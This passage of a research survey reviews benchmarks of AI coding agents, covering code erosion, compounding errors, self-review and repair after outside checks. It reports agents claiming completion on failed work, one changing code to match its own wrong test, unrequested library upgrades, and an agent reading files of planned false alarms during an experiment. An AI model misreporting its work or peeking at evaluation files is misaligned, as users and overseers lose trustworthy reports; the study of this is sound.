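Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted these failures. Standard measures of complexity and length for the functions from the first step did not predict them, but a change in how the functions handled bad input or errors did. For example, an agent may add a check that rejects an input the human version accepts, or return an empty value where the human version raises an error. Where the agent had made such a change, the odds that the failure was on agent code rather than human code were 1.83 times as high.

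The agent's code differed from the human version most clearly in how it behaved in cases the existing tests didn't cover, rather than in how tidy it was. Some of these differences are mistakes. Others may be reasonable choices that conflict with later tests, which people wrote for the human version. The differences also explain only part of the gap. In 262 cases, the agent's code differed from the human version and only the attempt on the agent's code failed. A language model traced the failing test to that difference in 21% of these cases, and the cause of most of the others is unknown.

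### Code that gets more tangled with each request

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' code changes as they keep extending it. It has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent starts each problem with an empty folder. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The descriptions specify only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself and build on it at later checkpoints.

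None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% excluding tests from earlier checkpoints. The study's main contribution is its two measures of code quality rather than these scores, which come from models dating from spring 2026 or earlier.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function has a mass:

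mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. It also has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so their combined mass is 10 × 4 × √25 = 200. Erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature inside the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, the function's mass rises to 360 and erosion to 64%. If the agent instead writes the feature as four more small functions of the same size and complexity as the others, erosion falls to 42%.

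The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = duplicated or wasteful lines / all lines

As the agents worked through a problem, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated nearly the same code for seven options.

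Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for these projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. But the agents wrote small new programs, while many of the projects had been through years of use and review, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have written for the same 36 problems.

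Erosion was also a poor predictor of whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint, with a correlation of −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It was slightly better at predicting the next checkpoint's cost, with a correlation of 0.167. A count of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for passing and 0.502 for cost.

An experiment with the agents' instructions also suggests that tangled code was not causing many of the failures. When the researchers told three GPT models to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, erosion fell by 34% to 58%. But the share of checkpoints at which the agents passed all the new tests fell by 2.6 and 4.1 points for two of the models, and rose by 2 points for the third. The extra instruction may have distracted the agents from getting the code right, which could hide a benefit from cleaner code. It also mostly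 lowered the starting level of erosion and verbosity, and for two of the three models the code still got worse as the work went on.

### Whether these results conflict

Agent code looks much worse than human code in SlopCodeBench but is almost as easy to build on in BOBA-Bench. Both can be true because SlopCodeBench's erosion and verbosity scores describe how code looks, while BOBA-Bench tests whether an agent can add the next feature. The two are almost unrelated in SlopCodeBench's data, and complexity didn't predict failures in CodeThread either. An agent can read a 240-line function in a moment, so the length may not hinder it, but it might hinder a person who has to check the function. None of the three studies tested how well people can build on agent code.

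CodeThread and BOBA-Bench measure the same effect, but the average drop in success rate was 5.5 points in CodeThread and 1 point in BOBA-Bench. Much of this gap comes from CodeThread's harder tasks. On BOBA-Bench, models failed about 5.7% of requests on the developers' code and 6.7% on their own correct code, an increase of roughly 18%. In CodeThread, failures rose from 49% to 54% of tasks, an increase of 11%. The relative increase was therefore no larger in CodeThread, though both estimates are imprecise. CodeThread's models were also older, and many of its tasks came from much larger codebases than BOBA-Bench's.

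Mistakes do far more harm than poor style in these experiments. On the same requests, the three models tested on both kinds of code failed more than twice as often on code with a silent miss as on the developers' code. The 11% to 18% increase in failures from poor style is small by comparison, but it can still matter over a long series of requests. At a failure rate of 5.7% per request, an agent completes 20 requests without a failure 31% of the time, compared with 25% at a rate of 6.7%.

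The result could also be different in longer projects. BOBA-Bench compared correct agent code with human code after at most 14 requests, CodeThread had two steps, and SlopCodeBench's problems had three to eight checkpoints. Code that gets more tangled at each step might do little harm after ten requests but a great deal after two hundred. In SlopCodeBench, the cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, which would fit that, but later checkpoints also involve larger programs and may simply require more work.

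### Code quality after teams adopt agents

Field data cover longer periods than these experiments, but they can't separate the effect of agents from other changes in a project. According to tianpan.co's *The AI-Generated Code Maintenance Trap* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon study followed 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The teams worked faster at first, but code complexity rose by 25% on average. Projects that grow faster also tend to become more complex, so the increase doesn't show that the added code was worse than what people would have written.

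Another way to judge code is by how long it lasts. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes the worry that agent code is "disposable", meaning that teams merge it quickly but soon change or delete it, which uses up the time they saved. As evidence, it cites GitClear, a company that analysed 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023 and reported that the share reverted or updated within two weeks rose as AI coding assistants spread. Those assistants mostly suggested code while a person typed, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that handle whole requests.

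Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of the open-source projects in their study before and after January 2024, a rough marker for when AI assistance spread. Erosion was higher in the later period in 59% of them, but the typical increase was only 0.014. Erosion rose over time in 53% of all the human projects, so most of this change could have happened without AI.

Results for one agent may not apply to another either. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code from five agents and from people in real projects. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code, with a median of four levels compared with three for the other agents and people, but its changes were also much larger. It also commented its code more than any other group, while the median change from Codex, Devin or a person contained no comments. But who wrote a change explained only about 1% of the variation in nesting and 10%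 of the variation in comments.

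## Why agents report wrong work as finished

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before submitting their work on 97% of requests. But agents mostly test whether the code does what they think the request means, so the tests don't catch misunderstandings of the request.

### How an agent's own tests confirm a mistake

Suppose a request says that shipping is free for orders over 50 euros, and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly 50 euros. It writes code that waives the charge at 50 euros and a test that expects no charge at that amount, so the test passes. The test would have caught a typing error, but it can't catch the misreading, because the agent based both the code and the test on it.

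In one Multi-step SWE run, an agent running Qwen 3.8 Max changed its code to match a wrong test. It was building email software that had to support MOVE, a command for moving messages between folders. According to Zeng and colleagues, the official specification was in the agent's working folder. But the agent had written a test with the command's arguments in the wrong order, and it reversed the order in its code to match.

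An agent's tests can also be right but too few. In another run, an agent using Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every sample test but got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Only 2 of the sample tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

Cuadron and Gupta checked how well a passing test run predicts success on BOBA-Bench. Of the 55,487 requests that agents submitted, 8.6% failed their hidden tests. Among those submitted after a passing local run, 8.3% failed. These accounted for 59% of all failures, which implies a failure rate of about 9% for the rest, so a passing run made very little difference. Testing is still useful, because agents presumably fix many mistakes when a test fails before they submit, and those mistakes aren't counted here. The remaining mistakes are mostly ones the agent's tests can't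 detect.

Writing the tests separately from the code doesn't solve the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the descriptions alone, then ran those tests on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites, depending on the model. Some suites didn't run. Others presumably checked for details that the description left open, or for behaviour it never asked for.

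An agent can catch mistakes by comparing its code with something it didn't write. In one migration chain in Multi-step SWE, an agent running GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but then compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. Zeng and colleagues give several such pairs of runs, but these are selected cases, so they show how a check can catch a mistake but not how often that happens.

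Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs and found that agents that spent a larger share of their actions on checking succeeded more often. But those runs included old agents that sometimes never ran the project's tests. Now that nearly all agents test their work, spending more time doesn't seem to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. When the same model both passed and failed the same request in Multi-step SWE, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

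Mehta found that silent failures were more common in shorter runs, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and the comparison mixes four models with very different run lengths. GPT-5 took about 10 actions per task, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet took 53.

### What agents write when they stop

Users often read only the agent's closing message. Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 requests from Multi-step SWE, including about 140 failed and 100 passed requests for each of nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the closing messages into four groups without being told which model had written them or whether the work had passed. When it sorted 209 of them again, it chose the same group 94.5% of the time.

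| Closing message | Share of failed requests |
|---|---|
| Reports completion and names no gap | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| Gives lack of time as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

Agents also gave a clean report, meaning one that claimed completion and named no gap, on 73% of the requests they passed. At the benchmark's overall failure rate of 65%, 650 of every 1,000 requests fail, and about 338 of those end with a clean report. About 256 of the 350 that pass also end with one. So 338 of the 594 clean reports, or 57%, are wrong, while about 77% of the other 406 requests fail. A clean report is therefore some evidence that the work succeeded, but it is still wrong more often than right.

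These figures apply to very large requests. On the smaller requests in BOBA-Bench, agents are usually correct when they report that work is finished, simply because they get most of it right.

Few agents stopped because they ran out of time. For six of the nine models, the median failed request used 24% to 37% of the time allowed, leaving 77 to 93 minutes. Only Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro often used all their time, on 39% and 24% of their failed requests. Even agents that named a specific problem typically stopped with 66 minutes left, although a timer in the working folder showed how much time remained. It is unclear from these runs whether more time would have helped, because failing agents so rarely used the time they had.

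Sometimes an agent notices a fault and still reports the work as finished. One chain in Multi-step SWE follows the releases of PDAL, a library for processing three-dimensional scans. An agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specifies 0. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release also returned NaN, and it stopped with more than three hours left. But the match suggested only that the earlier code had the same fault.

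### Submitting a change whether or not it is right

Mehta's study of older models, with five attempts at each of 50 tasks, shows how little the act of submitting reveals.

| Model | Attempts that submitted a change | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks with five submissions and no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
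| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Ranking the agents only by how often they returned a change would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5. About 71% of Gemini's submissions were correct, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

Gemini's missing submissions, which Mehta describes as honest failures, are easier for a user to notice, but they don't show that the model recognized its limits. On one task from the plotting library matplotlib, Gemini repeated the same few search commands in all five attempts until it reached the limit of 250 actions, without editing the code.

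One of the silent failures came from a task in the astronomy library Astropy, which was converting a certain kind of table column without telling the user. The developers' fix removed the conversion. Claude thought it was supposed to keep the conversion and add a warning, and spent 30 to 50 actions per attempt doing so. GPT-5 made the same mistake in 7 actions. Each model submitted a solution in all five of its attempts, and every solution failed.

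Mehta also tested what agents do when no change is needed, by giving them the original bug report with code that already contained the developers' fix. The right response was to find that the bug was gone and submit nothing, but each of the four models submitted an edit in 60% to 90% of its runs. The experiment used only ten tasks and counted any edit, so it doesn't show how many edits did harm. The results suggest that these models treated a request as a reason to change something, even when their own checks should have shown that the bug was gone.

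### Whether agents can judge finished code

A second agent could review each change before anyone builds on it. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models' BOBA-Bench runs and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written the code. Reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, using up to 60 model calls and 90 minutes per review. They then accepted the code, rejected it or abstained.

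The reviewers were right about 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
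| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the models accepted nearly all the code they reviewed. The three GPT models caught more wrong code, but only because they rejected about half of all the code. GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of pairs and, judging from the table, did the reverse in about 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only reviewer with a clear advantage over guessing, at 18.8% against about 4%.

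Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are wrong, and Opus 5.5 reviews all 1,000 at these rates. It rejects about 12 of the wrong changes and 74 of the correct ones, so only one rejection in seven is justified. The share of wrong changes falls from 5% before review to 4.2% among those it accepts. GPT-6 Astra rejects more than half of the correct changes, and 4.9% of the changes it accepts are still wrong. Reviewers may do better on ordinary work, because every pair in the experiment came from a request that the author had failed at least once.

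The wrong implementations were also unusually hard to spot, since the agent that wrote each one had already accepted it. Some may not be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta attribute 17% of BOBA-Bench failures to unfair hidden tests, and even a perfect reviewer would accept those implementations. But 17% is far too few to explain why most reviewers accepted around nine in ten of the implementations counted as wrong.

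The reviewers had the same trouble with tests as the authors. In 94% to 98% of reviews, they wrote tests that ran and exercised the code. But only 2% to 13% of these test suites, depending on the reviewer, failed the wrong version and passed the correct one.

Some reviewers were also more lenient towards their own code, even though they weren't told who wrote it. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations (14% to 34%, compared with 45% to 61%). Misreading the task the same way when writing and reviewing could explain the first gap but not the second. These models may be more likely to accept code that resembles what they would have written. Opus 5.5 showed a smaller bias, accepting 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'.

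### Faults that the request doesn't mention

Code can do everything a request asks and still contain a fault that its author never thought to test for. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents avoid such faults. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request makes a change and the second fixes a defect that the first introduced.

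In one real case, a contributor to the testing tool pytest changed how it recognizes a folder of installed libraries, so that it looked for a standard marker file. The change passed review. But conda, a widely used package manager, didn't create that file, so pytest began collecting tests from the installed libraries. The problem was discovered 23 days later. Across the benchmark that includes this case, the median time between a change and its fix was 88 days.

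The agent receives a description of the first change and the code from before that change. Its work must pass the tests from that change and the tests from the later fix, which the agent knows nothing about. On average, the eleven models solved 60.7% of the original tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. So about three quarters of the solutions that would have passed an ordinary benchmark failed a test for the later defect.

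A model could do well on the stated task and still show little foresight. Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved the most tasks, 92.0%, but it solved only 20.8% without the defect. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks solved without the defect, 24.5%.

The missing fixes were often simple. One task was to swap the order of two operations in a Python library. After the swap, the library read its input values twice, but many users supplied a generator, a Python object that yields its values only once. The developers later fixed the problem with a single line, but all eleven models missed it.

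To find out whether agents couldn't write the fixes or didn't see the need for them, Patel and colleagues gave five of the models a description of each defect and the developers' code that contained it. The models fixed 91.2% of the defects. When nobody mentioned the defect, the same models had solved 19.9% of the original tasks without it. Fixing a known defect is easier because the agent doesn't also have to make the original change, but that can't account for such a large gap, so the agents mostly failed to notice the problem.

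The agents were slightly better at avoiding defects that cause a visible error (18.5%) than those that silently produce a wrong result (12.5%). This fits how agents check their work, because almost any test that reaches the faulty code will reveal a crash, while a wrong result is caught only if the test checks for the right one.

These results do not show that people have more foresight than agents. The developer who wrote each change and whoever reviewed it missed the defect, so the original developers would score zero on the benchmark. The benchmark also contains only changes that later turned out to be faulty, so its 14.8% does not estimate how many ordinary agent changes are sound.

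### Whether telling agents to look harder helps

Patel and colleagues tried two remedies on three models. In the first, they told the agent to read how the rest of the project uses the code, looking for cases the description might not cover. In the second, they ran the harness's built-in review command after the agent had finished and let it repair what it found. Each cell below gives the share of original tasks solved, followed by the share solved without the later defect.

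| Model | No extra help | Instruction to look for missing cases | Review afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% / 18.4% | 82.5% / 31.6% | 69.8% / 24.1% | 70.3% / 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% / 24.5% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 68.4% / 35.8% | 64.6% / 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% / 17.0% | 44.8% / 13.7% | 57.1% / 18.4% | 42.5% / 14.2% |

The instruction helped the two stronger models more than it hurt them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, avoided many more defects and solved only slightly fewer of the original tasks. Sonnet 5 scored 15 points lower on the original tasks, with no benefit in return.

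The paper's introduction says that popular review skills don't raise the share of tasks solved without the later defect, but its results show an increase for all three models. Sonnet 5's increase was only three tasks and could be luck. Opus 5's was 11 percentage points, and about half of the tasks it solved after the review were free of the defect, up from about a third. The review also raised Opus 5's failure rate on the original tasks by 9 percentage points.

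In a task on the Python web library aiohttp, Opus 5 missed a defect in how the library closed connections when it worked without the instruction. With the instruction, it avoided the defect but also made extra clean-up changes that broke the tests for the original task.

Mehta had less success with instructions. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing left Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about 65% and moved GPT-5 only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first left it at 44.0%. An agent that has misread the issue will presumably repeat the misreading in its statement or test and carry on. The instruction in Foresight-SWE tells the agent to look at other code, which may reveal something it missed at first. The two studies also used models of different ages, which may partly explain the different results.

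### Whether newer models report gaps more often

Current models differ greatly in how often they report that something is missing. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a gap in 68% of its failed requests and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%. None of the other seven models did so in more than 37%. When the two Claude models reported no gaps, their work was also more likely to be correct, partly because they failed less often overall.

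| Model | All requests that failed | Requests that failed after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

The harness doesn't seem to explain why some models named gaps in their work more often than others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro ran in Claude Code, as the two Claude models did, but named gaps much less often. Newer models don't always name more gaps either. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after Opus 5.5 but is among the models that named fewer.

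Zeng and colleagues didn't test earlier versions of these models, so their data can't show whether gap reports are becoming more common. The closest evidence comes from BOBA-Bench's review experiment, which tested a related skill, recognizing wrong code. Claude Opus improved with each version released between May and September 2026, from 4.8% of pairs judged correctly by Opus 4.8 to 9.7% by Opus 5 and 18.8% by Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models got worse, from 12.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 8.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, both released in September.

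## How outside checks and repair limit the damage

Agents are bad at judging finished code, whether their own or another agent's, but they can often fix a mistake once an outside check reveals it. The check can be a test, a person or a reference program, as long as it is independent of the agent. If the check happens before the next request, the agent can fix the mistake before other code depends on it.

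### Why early checks slow compounding

Suppose an agent fails 5% of requests, and a check then gives it a chance to fix the code before the next request. Let r be the share of failures it fixes. If requests are independent, the chance of getting through n of them with no mistake left in the code is

P = (1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))^n

Over 20 requests, that chance is 36% if the agent fixes none of its failures, 60% if it fixes half of them and 90% if it fixes nine out of ten. Compounding stops completely only if the agent fixes every failure. Fixing mistakes also keeps later requests from building on them, a benefit the formula leaves out.

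Early checks also reduce the work a second attempt takes. In the same example, suppose the agent retries a request once if its first try fails the check, and the second try is independent of the first. It then completes 99.75% of requests and 95% of 20-request series, with about one extra attempt per series. If it instead does the whole series twice and a final check picks out a correct version if there is one, the chance of success is only 59%.

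Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct one. On BOBA-Bench, agents completed 71% of chains at least once in eight attempts, compared with 51% in a single attempt. But a user who didn't have the hidden tests and picked one of the eight at random would still have a 51% chance of getting a correct one, and a reviewing agent would improve those odds only slightly.

When a command fails with an error message, the message alerts the agent to the problem. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) analysed about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful and failed runs had similar numbers of errors (2.09 and 2.71 per task), but agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% in failed ones. That leaves about 0.1 unresolved errors in a successful run and 0.7 in a failed one. Part of this difference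 is expected, because an unresolved error can itself make a run fail. Agents recovered from most of the errors they could see, such as a mistyped option or a missing permission, but some mistakes produce no error message for them to react to.

### What one message and one repair achieve

Cuadron and Gupta tested a check that reports only that the code failed, not what was wrong. They reran all 280 chains with ten models. If hidden tests failed after a request, the agent got one chance to repair the code before the next request. It did this in a new conversation, which contained the description of the request and a message that external verification had failed. The chain continued even if the repair failed, and there was no repair after the twentieth request.

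Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The table compares one attempt per chain with and without the message. The last two columns give the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some point, even if the agent later fixed the failure.

| Model | Completed, no message | Completed, with message | A passing test broke, no message | A passing test broke, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
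| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
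| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

The gains range from 1 to 22 points. They are larger than chance would explain for seven models, but not for the three GPT models. GLM-5.3's gain of 22 points is probably too high, because its score in the attempt without the message was low by chance. It completed 51.2% of chains over eight attempts, and measured from that rate, its gain is about 17 points, close to that of GLM-5.3-Flash.

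The repairs increased the number of model calls in the median chain by 8% to 35%, depending on the model, whereas eight full attempts required eight times as many calls as one.

But the repairs also broke code that had worked. The share of chains with a regression rose for every model, by 3 to 9 percentage points, though only four of these increases are clearly more than chance. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent starting the repair without the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it has to work out what the code does before it can fix it.

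In a separate experiment, five models worked through each chain of requests in one conversation. A chain counted as complete only if every request passed, either immediately or after one repair. Allowing repairs raised completion by 8 to 16 points. GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points and GPT-5.6 gained 15, compared with 3 and 1 when repairs took place in new conversations. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 gained about the same in both settings. The GPT models may therefore depend more on having access to the conversation in which they wrote the code, although the two experiments define completion differently.

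Repaired mistakes also stopped harming later work. In the one-conversation runs, the five models failed the next request 7% of the time after a successful repair, 27% after an unsuccessful one, and 9% after a request they had completed correctly the first time. Some of the difference may arise because the mistakes that agents manage to repair are in easier parts of a project.

### Repeating the message or naming the failing test

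A user who sees that something is wrong can either repeat the complaint until the agent fixes the problem or say what is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta compared these options by starting from the same failures each time and measuring how often the agent repaired them. The messages that said what was wrong listed the names of the failing tests but did not include their code.

| Setting and model | Message once | Message repeated | Failing tests named, once |
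|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 53.9% (up to 8 rounds) | 46.4% |
| Same conversation, Kimi K3 | 29.5% | 58.7% (up to 8 rounds) | 46.8% |
| New conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% (up to 4 rounds) | 44.5% |
| New conversation, GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% (up to 4 rounds) | 37.1% |

In the same conversation, naming the tests once achieved about as much as three to four rounds of the plain message. Further rounds helped less and less, and none after the fourth added more than about 3 points. In new conversations, four rounds of the plain message achieved much less than one round that named the tests.

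The name of a failing test can help an agent find what it broke. In the cleo example, the failing tests were called test_argument_decorator and test_option_decorator, which would have pointed GPT-5.6 to the two decorators it had broken. Without those names, the plain message leaves the agent with the same understanding of the request that led to the mistake.

More information also led to bigger edits. In new conversations, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol broke a working test in about 12% of repairs when given the names, compared with 5% to 7% when given only the plain message.

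The table can't show how much harm a new conversation does, because the two settings use different models and count different failures. The new-conversation rates count a test at every point in a chain where it is still failing, so an unrepaired mistake counts again at each later request. Another measure counts each test only when it first fails. In the main experiment, 28% to 60% of newly failing tests passed after the next request when agents got the message, compared with 8% to 30% when they didn't.

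### When the check is sometimes wrong

People sometimes report a fault that isn't there. To see how such false reports affect the agents, Cuadron and Gupta used hidden tests to report every real failure and also rejected some correct work at random. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra worked through 100 chains each in one conversation.

| | No check | Perfect check | 1 in 10 correct submissions rejected | Half of correct submissions rejected |
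|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

When agents were told that their correct code was wrong, they almost always edited it, much as Mehta's agents edited code in which the bug was already gone. About 98% of these false alarms left the work still passing, but the rare breakages added up. When half of the correct submissions were rejected, each chain had about seven false alarms, which ended 10% of GPT-5.6's chains and 12% of GPT-6 Astra's. The extra rounds also used about a third of all model calls.

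The researchers had to run this experiment twice because, in the first run, the agents could read files listing the planned false alarms from their working environment. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts. In those attempts, it was more likely to resubmit its work unchanged after a false alarm.

False alarms did more damage when each repair started a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the 100 chains with no check, 76% with a perfect check, and 67% when the researchers rejected half of its correct work. When the false-alarm rate was one in ten, no model with available results did measurably worse than with a perfect check.

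In all these experiments, the check caught every failure that the hidden tests could detect. A user trying out the program would miss some of them, so the gains are closer to an upper limit for this kind of message.

### Voting on a million steps

Agreement between several answers can sometimes substitute for a missing outside check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models working alone went wrong within a few hundred moves.

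Each model call handled a single move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and the model returned the next move and the position after it. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

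1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. If each call is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99), making one call per move would typically fail within the first hundred or so moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step.

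Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering, with a lead of three. The model solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The method depends on errors being independent. If a model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, voting selects the wrong answer. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. But answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so the system discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

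This method is poorly suited to programming requests. A program can count matching answers in the puzzle because correct moves are identical, but correct functions usually differ from one another. Agents also tend to repeat a mistake when they retry a programming task, as GPT-5 did in Mehta's study, so the wrong answer would often win the vote. The puzzle's prompt also included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues mostly leave to future work how to find a strategy and split a problem into steps.

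### Large programs built against existing ones

Agents have also written large programs when they could compare their work with existing software. In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access. The work cost just under $20,000.

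To check the compiler, Carlini first had the agents work through existing test suites, each choosing a different failing test. When nearly all of those tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The Linux kernel was harder because it is one huge program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

The solution was to use GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it didn't, the agent could narrow the selection until it found the faulty file. This let each agent work on a different bug.

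The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites. But it failed on some other projects, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. It also relied on GCC to compile the code for an early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32.

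Even with extensive tests, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. To stop this, Carlini added a system that tested each change, but late attempts to fix the remaining problems still frequently broke working code. The agents also needed human help. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment, including new tests for mistakes that kept appearing. He warns that the check must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

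Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR and released in June 2026, turns this kind of work into a standard test. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. They can read the documentation, run the original program on any input, and test their version against a set of visible examples. The agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average.

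Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands for biologists, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed on an unusual case in a command for editing dates, so strictly speaking they don't count as solutions.

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at launch, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44%. No model solved any of the largest programs, though failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

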